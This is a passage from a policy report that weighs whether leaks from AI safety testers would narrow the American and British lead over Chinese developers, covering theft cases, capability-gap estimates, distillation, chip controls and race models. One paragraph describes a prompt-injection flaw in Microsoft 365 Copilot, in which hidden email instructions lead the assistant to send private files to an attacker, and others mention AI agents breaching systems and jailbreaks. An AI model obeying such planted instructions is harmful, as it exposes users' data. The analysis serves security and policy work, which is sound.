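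The LLaMA leak shows that a model can get out after its developer shares it. It is weaker evidence about today's safety tests, because Meta sent researchers the model's weights, while outside testers now usually send questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers. A careless tester can still lose a report or a password, but has no copy of the weights to leak.

### Linwei Ding and Google

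Much more is known about the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, because it went to trial. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on systems that link thousands of AI chips into a supercomputer. According to The Wire China, he pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors dated the first thefts to May 2022, when Ding was talking to the chairman of a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer.

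Ding eventually uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets, covering how Google designs specialised chips and organises them into machines that train large models. Knowledge of this equipment is close to process knowledge and very different from a table of test scores.

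Google took about a year and a half to notice Ding's uploads. In early December 2023, its security staff spotted 66 files that he had sent to his personal account. An investigator questioned him by video, not knowing that he was in China. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Investigators checked the logs from his laptop only after someone tipped Google off, three weeks later, about his activities in Beijing. They found hundreds of uploaded files.

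There is little evidence of what rivals gained. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Ding forwarded the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them. They alleged that a product video he made for MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, showed Google's technology, and logs recorded an executive there watching it. MiraclePlus later agreed to invest in his company, Zhisuan, for a 7% stake. The known effect is that Ding attracted an investor and some prospective customers, but nobody has shown that a Chinese company used Google's files to build a better supercomputer.

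Some would-be employers also doubted that his experience would be much use to them. One company's technical department thought that Google's employees might not adapt well elsewhere because its systems were largely home-made and tightly integrated. The department was judging an engineer rather than the 105 secret documents, but its doubts suggest that stolen process knowledge describing one part of a system may be of little help to a company that lacks the other parts.

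In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the crime as theft for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts, ruling that too little evidence showed Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

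On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The list has five Chinese entities, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

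The espionage ruling matters to the leak argument because, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out, a company in China is not the Chinese state. The court record supports a competitiveness hazard in Bostrom's sense but does not establish an enemy hazard. MLex reported that the judge found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. Even without proof that Ding intended to benefit the state, it might have benefited, particularly as his prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputing company.

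In an exchange from August 2022 that came up at the trial, the start-up's chairman asked Ding to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding answered that they applied to the documents, but not to the knowledge once someone had left the job. Whether or not he was right about the law, this kind of knowledge is hard to contain, because a company can search for stolen files but not a former employee's memory.

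### The recorder at OpenAI

Information can also leak before anyone writes it down. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The company added a camera, which filmed one of its engineers entering the room and checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The authorities arrested the engineer on 9 October on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and the engineer first appeared in court on 13 October.

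OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement does not cover what the recorder picked up in a room used by executives, where people might discuss a launch date or a bad test result. According to the prosecutors' account in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), the device had been in place for about two days and stored its contents in encrypted form. The criminal complaint does not explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with any recordings. No rival is known to have been involved or to have benefited.

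### Ways in through suppliers

Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said that in October 2026 their AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for researchers who look for security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

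The intruders were researchers who disclosed the weakness, so the direct harm seems to have been small. The route they used is worrying because a developer can guard its weights closely while its staff discuss unreleased models in ordinary messaging software. A summary of a test result is also much easier to put in a message than a model is. If AI agents can find such a route within a day, attackers need fewer skilled people, and the chance of a leak rises at every organisation that holds the information.

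Hurel and colleagues describe other failures of the same type. In 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot from the company Salesloft, and used them to take large amounts of data from businesses that had connected Drift to their customer records. The attackers mainly wanted more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys, so access through a mundane tool like a chatbot could lead to more important systems.

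One of Anthropic's contractors left a folder open that contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Business Insider found it, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the contents maliciously. The folder revealed a small part of the fine-tuning process, which was probably of modest value, and the leak did not result from a failure of Anthropic's own security.

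Researchers at Aim Security Labs found a weakness in Microsoft 365's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and when Copilot processed the email, it could send private files or messages to the attacker's server. An assistant with this kind of flaw could leak a testing body's reports even if no employee opened a suspicious attachment or gave away a password.

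### Testers and the missing cases

An evaluator's security can also fail, as AISI's containment incident in August 2026 showed. But most of the thefts and intrusions above began with developers' employees or suppliers. Only the LLaMA weights leaked after a developer had given them to outside researchers. This suggests that developers account for a large share of the risk and that a well-chosen tester may add little to it. The evidence is weak, though, because developers employ far more people than testing institutes do, so they would produce most of the known cases even if the average tester were as likely to leak as the average employee.

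None of these cases involves a government institute's confidential results reaching a rival. That is weak evidence that it never happens, partly because leaks are hard to detect. Google had logs of every upload from Ding's laptop and still needed a tip to discover the scale of the theft. An official who reads a two-page report and describes it to a friend leaves no log. If a rival then changed its research plans, it would be hard to tell whether it had used leaked information or come up with the idea itself.

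Those who detect a leak may not announce it. Hurel and colleagues write that disclosure of incidents involving frontier models is limited, and that no comprehensive system exists for reporting them publicly. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to handle a leak quietly, and the developer may not want its investors to hear about it either.

Government testing is also too recent to have much of a record. The totals given earlier for AISI and CAISI come to roughly 70 evaluations. If each evaluation had a 4% chance of leaking and every leak were discovered, there would still be about a one-in-seventeen chance of seeing no leaks. With an 8% chance of leaking and only half of all leaks discovered, the odds of seeing none would be the same.

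## Whether a leak would shorten the UK and US lead

The third and fourth premises of the leak argument concern what happens after a rival obtains confidential information from a safety test. The third is that the rival acts on the information before it would have learned the same thing anyway, and the fourth is that doing so narrows the British or American lead. Both are about time, so the size of the lead matters. A leak that saves a rival two weeks would be serious if the lead were a month but trivial if it were a year.

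### Leads in models, chips, talent and adoption

The lead in this argument is measured in time. If the best Chinese developer will take nine months to match today's best American model, the lead is nine months, even if the Americans have a better model by then.

A country can also lead in the resources that go into models or in how widely people use them, and the United States does not lead on every measure. American companies attracted $285.9 billion in private AI investment against $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and American rules restrict who may buy the most advanced Nvidia chips. But the same Stanford index recorded an 89% fall in the migration of AI talent to the United States, and China was installing industrial robots at nine times the American rate. In November 2026 the House Homeland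 Security Committee and the House's select committee on China reported that American businesses of all sizes were increasingly choosing Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such models, and the businesses liked that they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the American ones.

A leaked test result is directly relevant only to the lead in model capability. A rival gains no chips from it, and gains customers only if it leads to a better product.

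### What Britain has to lose

Britain has no capability lead of its own. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has come from the United States since 2023. The closed models that set the standard in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, all come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but its owner is American, and Epoch AI lists its Gemini 3.5 Flash under the United States.

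Britain does have early knowledge. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for network defenders to prepare before attackers can download an equally capable model. The "UK advantage" in the leak argument is therefore mostly a share in an American advantage, held on American terms, as Britain's 17 days without access in September 2026 showed. Britain could lose that share after a leak from AISI if the US government or the companies stopped cooperating, which they might do even if China learned nothing from the leaked page.

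### How far behind Chinese models are

Most published estimates measure something slightly different from the lead as defined above. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was where the laggard is now. The forward-looking gap, which is the lead as this report defines it, is how long the laggard will need to reach today's frontier. Analysts usually report the backward-looking gap because estimating the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

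To express either gap in months, an analyst first has to put all the models on one scale. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) borrowed a technique from exam design called item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference:

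*p*<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

CAISI estimated each model's capability and each task's difficulty from the test results, then compared the Chinese model's release date with that of the American model that matched its capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, against 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

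DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one high-school mathematics contest, so it can no longer distinguish them. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report.

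This also explains most headlines that give the gap as a percentage. The Stanford index put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026 and concluded that it had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence analysts measured it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3%. A small percentage gap can accompany a long delay if nearly every good model passes the tests. Converting the percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores on those tests rise.

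The estimates in months are closer together, and all are backward-looking. In the table, GLM-5.2 is a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. CAISI tested the model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Kimi K3 is a very large model that Moonshot AI, also of Beijing, announced in July 2026.

| Who measured it | Chinese model | Months behind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | Nine benchmarks in five fields, some unpublished |
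| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 | Benchmarks the company selected |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 overall, 4 in hacking | A similar set of benchmarks |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks only |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model at each date since 2023 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | A preliminary score on Epoch's index |
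| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Artificial Analysis index, weighted towards everyday coding and agent work |

Kimi K3 produced the widest disagreement. It beat the leading American models in a test of web-page coding, and the news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a very different result for hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Across 41 known flaws in a web browser's software, it never achieved the most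 serious kind of break-in, which the best American models managed about 20 times.

The gap in hacking ability may not have lasted long. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model built complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and judged it too dangerous for general release.

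The evidence suggests a lead of four to eight months in overall capability as of mid-2026. The lead that matters to the argument is probably longer. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Z.ai would each need nearly nine months from April 2026 to match Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, with a range from about six and a half months to a year. American developers also hold models back. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and comparisons of release dates leave out that interval. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have scored them slightly too low, which would overstate the lead.

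### The time limit on a leak

A leak speeds a rival up by at most about the time until the rival would have learned the same fact anyway. If the model's release would reveal the fact *D* months later, the leak lets the rival start work *D* months earlier and, if the work takes equally long either way, finish *D* months earlier. The gain is smaller if the rival might have found the answer itself in the meantime, and zero if something other than the missing fact was holding the rival back.

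An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a leak's value runs out. Suppose a rival knows of five research directions but not which one of them works, and each takes a month to try. If it tries them in random order, it is equally likely to succeed after one, two, three, four or five months, so it takes three months on average. A leak that reveals the right direction cuts this to one month, saving two.

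Now suppose the leader would publish the answer after one month. Without a leak, the rival spends that month on one of the five, with a one-in-five chance of choosing correctly and finishing by the end of it. Otherwise it reads the published answer and finishes in the second month. It takes an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 months, so the leak saves only 0.8 months.

| When the answer becomes public | Average time without the leak | Time the leak saves |
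|---|---|---|
| At once | 1.0 months | None |
| After 1 month | 1.8 months | 0.8 months |
| After 2 months | 2.4 months | 1.4 months |
| After 3 months | 2.8 months | 1.8 months |
| Never | 3.0 months | 2.0 months |

This example assumes the leak reveals more than it usually would, because a test report seldom names the method behind a result. If the leak only let the rival rule out two of the five directions, the average search would fall from three months to two, saving one month even if nobody ever published the answer. A rival with enough staff and chips could try all five directions at once and finish in a month with or without the leak. The leak would lower that rival's costs by sparing it four failed experiments, but the lead would stay the same.

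A wait for chips can also cancel the time a rival gains from a leak. If the rival cannot get chips for its next big training run for six months, it will have found the answer itself by then, even with the worst luck, so a leak would not bring the run forward.

The limit is "about" *D* because developers cannot change course every day. Suppose a company starts a new model every six months and fixes the design at the start. If an idea leaks one month before publication, the leak helps only if the company starts a model during that month, which is a one-in-six chance. The company then uses the idea six months earlier than it otherwise would have. The average gain is still one month, but an occasional rival would gain far more than *D*, and it might keep gaining if it used its new model to speed up its own research.

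For the basic facts in a test report, *D* is usually short. Outside evaluators had about a week each with two of Anthropic's models before release. *D* was longer for Mythos Preview. If someone had leaked that model's hacking scores on the day Anthropic's staff first had the model, rivals would have learned of them about six weeks early. Zhipu matched the model at building attacks about five months after the announcement. The leak might have brought that forward by around six weeks, assuming that Zhipu's engineers would have changed their plans because of a score.

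The time limit supports Thurnherr's distinction between results that an institute shares before release and results it shares afterwards. It also suggests a finer rule, since a score becomes less useful to a rival each week. A report that leaks the day before a launch tells a rival almost nothing about the model's general ability that the launch won't, though it can still reveal other facts that would stay hidden after release.

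### What release does not reveal

Customers can question a released model for years without learning how its developer prepared the data or which earlier experiments failed. For this kind of process knowledge, *D* is the time until the rival works it out alone, hires someone who knows, or reads a paper by a third company that found the same thing. In the example above, that puts the rival in the bottom row of the table, and the rival may have many such searches to make. Anthropic said it redacted evidence from a METR assessment in November 2026 because it feared speeding up other developers.

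How much time a secret saves a rival also depends on the rival's supply of chips. For example, a leaked training method might halve the computing power needed for a given result. A company whose computing power doubles every six months could have reached the same point in six months by buying hardware, so the secret saves it six months. If export controls slow that doubling to every two years, the same secret saves it two years. A shortage of chips therefore makes knowledge about efficiency more valuable to a rival, though it may remain well behind the frontier after using that knowledge.

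Stolen weights would close the whole lead at once, because the thief would have the leader's current capability. The gap would start to reopen with the next American model, unless the thief had also learned how to build a successor. But as the evidence on access showed, outside testers rarely hold weights or much knowledge of how to build models, so they could not cause most of the leaks with the longest-lasting effects.

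### Distillation

Chinese developers have been catching up without any known leak from a testing body. American officials most often attribute this to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory in which they accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Two months later the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. They wrote that Chinese developers had used networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers.

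The most detailed figures are in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank. It reports that Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies: Alibaba (more than 28.8 million), MiniMax (13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). These are Anthropic's allegations, and nobody has independently verified them.

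Even if the counts are right, they do not measure how much the copying helped. Moonshot had the strongest Chinese model in July 2026, with about an eighth as many alleged exchanges as Alibaba. However, the figures cover different periods, and a company could make better use of fewer answers. SCSP warns that the narrowing of the gap does not establish its cause. By its approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the Chinese frontier was 26 points behind in September 2023 and three behind in January 2025, but nine behind by November 2025, a widening that distillation alone does not explain.

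The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that Kimi K3's poor hacking results supported the charge. The inference is plausible, because American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their models' answers would have few good examples to copy. But a company that had given little attention to hacking would get the same results.

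Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it on their own models, but the American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. scaling01 lists some other factors: following is easier than leading because the leader's products show which direction to take, developers can train towards well-known benchmarks, and looking only at the fastest-growing Chinese companies makes progress seem faster than is typical.

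The delay of Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is better evidence of an effect. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies were improving their safeguards against distillation, according to a single anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The delay had other causes too, but it suggests that answers from American models were saving Z.ai time.

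A rival can begin distilling a model only after its release, because it needs an account with access to the model. It can then move quickly, and SCSP reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its launch. If the American official is right that distillation is the main reason the gap is narrowing, most of the catching up begins at release, when the head start from a leaked test result ends. Keeping the result secret would not slow that catching up.

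### Chips

Chinese companies have also depended on American chips, many of which they rented in other countries to avoid import controls. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, cites a report in the newsletter The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Anyone who supplies American chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s.

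Moonshot soon dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, The Information reported in *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If the company loses all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, people familiar with the company told The Business Times. Its next large model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027. According to the same report, the rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

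A rough calculation from Moonshot's forecast suggests that losing the chips would put its models three months further behind the frontier on average, and six months further by the end of a release cycle. Suppose each model arrives four months behind the frontier and falls another month behind every month. If its successor arrives after six months, the model is ten months behind by then and has averaged seven. If the successor takes a year, the model is 16 months behind by then and has averaged ten. This assumes that new models would still arrive as close to the frontier as before, but with fewer chips they might well arrive further behind. Other Chinese developers could fill some of the gap between releases, and the forecast comes from insiders who may want to discourage the rule. Even so, the effect is several times the 0.8 months that a generous leak saved in the example.

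### Secrets or computing power

Whether a leak could ever matter as much as chips depends on what is keeping American developers ahead.

The strongest argument that secrecy protects the lead is that Chinese developers have done so well with few resources. They had about 4% as much private investment as American developers, although the House Homeland Security Committee points out that they also receive state money and subsidised computing power. They worked under export controls and still came within several months of the frontier. Good technique must account for much of that. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights), perform like models about three or four times that size. If technique can replace chips to this extent, American developers' unpublished methods may account for a large part of their lead. Z.ai's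 trouble when distillation became harder also fits this view, because it suggests that the company still needed something it had been learning from American models.

The argument that the lead depends on computing power draws on evidence from frontier models. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained most of these models' performance. Moonshot's best model was also by far the largest open-weight model when it appeared, and the company apparently needed chips abroad to build it. On this view, Chinese engineers have already shown that they can find good methods themselves, so learning a few more from a leak would not help them much, but they have not been able to make enough advanced chips. Computing power also limits how many copies of a finished model a country can run, which is why scaling01 argues that benchmark comparisons understate the American lead.

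The two views disagree most about process knowledge. If secrets decide the race, a leaked account of how an American company trained its model could take months off the lead, and the effect would last. The same leak would help mostly with smaller models if computing power decides it. Weights are valuable on either view, and perhaps more so if computing power is decisive, because a thief gets the result of a training run it could not have carried out itself.

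A leaked headline score would do little to help a rival catch up, whether secrets or chips matter most, because it doesn't reveal the method or provide any chips. Detailed results are a little more useful if secrets matter most, since they can suggest where to search, but the time limit still applies to anything the release will make public. The fourth premise is therefore weak on either view for most of what testers hold, but much stronger for the process knowledge that a tester may pick up through deeper access.

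The new chip rule should provide some evidence on how much technique matters relative to computing power. If Moonshot loses its overseas computing power and still releases a model close to the frontier early in 2027, technique matters more than the company's insiders expect. A long delay would suggest that computing power matters more, but Moonshot would also be facing stronger safeguards against distillation in the same months, so it would be hard to tell which had caused the delay.

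## Effects on national security

The fifth premise of the leak argument is that a narrower lead would harm security or the market. A leak could harm national security in four main ways. Each requires a different kind of information, and only one clearly depends on the lead.

### Four security harms

A rival state might obtain a dangerous capability sooner, such as a model that can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, but only if it got model weights, process knowledge or an effective elicitation method. A table of test scores would not give it access to a model, which the US government has treated as a danger in itself. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, and the company said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026).

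A state could apply a leaked elicitation method to a model it already has, and Chinese developers have very capable ones. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the start-up MiniMax said its M4 model had found and patched many severe, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. MiniMax said M4 had also broken published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken before, and had combined several flaws to attack the company's own systems. A leaked method that raised such a model's success rate could be dangerous within days, whereas news that an American model can do the same things would add little to the danger.

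A rival could also learn what American or British testers have found that a model can do in cyber operations or weapons science, if the leak included results for individual tasks. Results from a version without safeguards would be the most useful. Suppose a report shows that a model reliably breaks into one brand of router. A rival government could replace its routers, and an American plan to use that ability against it would fail, even though the American lead in capability would be unchanged. In weapons science, the testers' marking of the answers may be more sensitive than the model's score. Government testers use secret knowledge to judge the answers, so marked answers would show a reader which suggestions about a weapon are correct.

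States sometimes want rivals to know their capabilities, as a deterrent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as examples. A high overall test score might deter an enemy in the same way, but the list of tasks used in the test would help that enemy prepare.

Criminals and hostile states could learn which safeguards fail, but to exploit this they would need a working jailbreak or at least a good idea of where the weakness lies. The harm is limited by what attackers can already do with open-weight models. CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. A leaked jailbreak for a closed American model therefore gives an attacker only the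 capabilities that model has beyond the best open one, and only until the developer fixes the fault. Reports of past break-ins at developers could do more lasting damage. Thurnherr warns that a detailed report could reveal a company's vulnerabilities and make theft of its models more likely.

Finally, an ally may stop sharing after a breach of trust. A leak of almost any confidential document could cause this, even one that is useless to a rival, because the ally would be judging how carefully the recipient handles secrets. Redacting the dangerous passages would therefore do less to prevent this harm than to prevent the others. Britain lost access for 17 days in September 2026, though for a different stated reason. An outside test can last as little as a week, so AISI could miss an entire test during an interruption of that length.

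### Racing to the Precipice

A rival may also change its behaviour simply because it learns how far ahead or behind it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

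A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team can gain at most one point in the race by skipping all precautions, so capability usually decides the winner when µ is large.

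Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium). The outcome depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level *s*. Lowering it by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*ne*).

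If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams take more safety precautions because they will probably win without skipping them. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is how strongly each team objects to another team winning.

If every team knows everything, only the gap ∆ between the top two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team could overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − ∆, for an expected payoff of about *s* − ∆. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the fraction of the payoff it loses when the leader wins. The leader can raise its safety level until these two payoffs are equal, at *s* = ∆/*e*.

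No team's safety level can exceed 1. The overall chance of disaster is the average across all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster when µ is small | Chance of disaster when µ is large |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(*ne*), if µ < *ne* | 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*), if µ < *k* | *k*<sup>*n*</sup>/((*n* + 1)µ<sup>*n*</sup>) |
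| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ<sup>*n*</sup>) |

With two teams, the formulas give these results:

| Enmity *e* | Importance of capability µ | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
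| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Ignorance is always safest, but it is hardly an option for real developers, so comparing the last two columns is more useful. In most rows, the danger rises when the teams learn about each other.

The row with full enmity and µ = 3 shows why. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is below 2, so the winner has cut corners only if both teams are below 2. This happens four times in nine, and those winners give up a third of full safety on average. When both capabilities are known, the leader cuts corners whenever the gap is below 1. This happens five times in nine, and those leaders give up just over half of full safety on average, because small gaps, which are the most dangerous, are also the most common. As µ grows, the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/µ<sup>2</sup> when teams know only their own capability,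 but only 1/µ when they know both.

The exception is the row with an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1. In that case, a team that knows only its own capability would choose complete safety only if its capability were at least 1.5, which no team has. If both teams know the gap between their capabilities, a lead of 0.5 is enough. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping it private when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

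The same model offers some support for the fifth premise. The leaks considered so far change what teams know, but leaked process knowledge would also change what a rival can do. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, enmity is 1, and each side knows the other's position. If stolen methods raise the rival's capability from 0.9 to 1.3, the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%. A real lead can also give the leader time for precautions. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve safeguards, and it might have found this harder with a rival a few weeks behind.

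Real developers face a somewhat different situation. They release models repeatedly, so there may be no single winner, and some safety work also makes a model more reliable and easier to sell. The percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not estimates of how likely a disaster is.

### When luck decides part of the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of their set-up, with two states as the competitors, but let luck affect the result. If the two states' scores are *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, the first wins with probability:

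e<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. At *m* = 0, each state is equally likely to win. At *m* = 6, a state that is 0.2 points ahead wins 77% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, luck stops mattering and the model becomes the two-team version of the older one.

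In both papers, ignorance is safest and enmity makes a race more dangerous, but the papers differ on whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. In the older model, this knowledge never lowers the risk for two teams with full enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it can lower the risk even when enmity is high, provided luck matters enough. In their model, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, openness is safer when *m* is below about 6 and privacy is safer above that.

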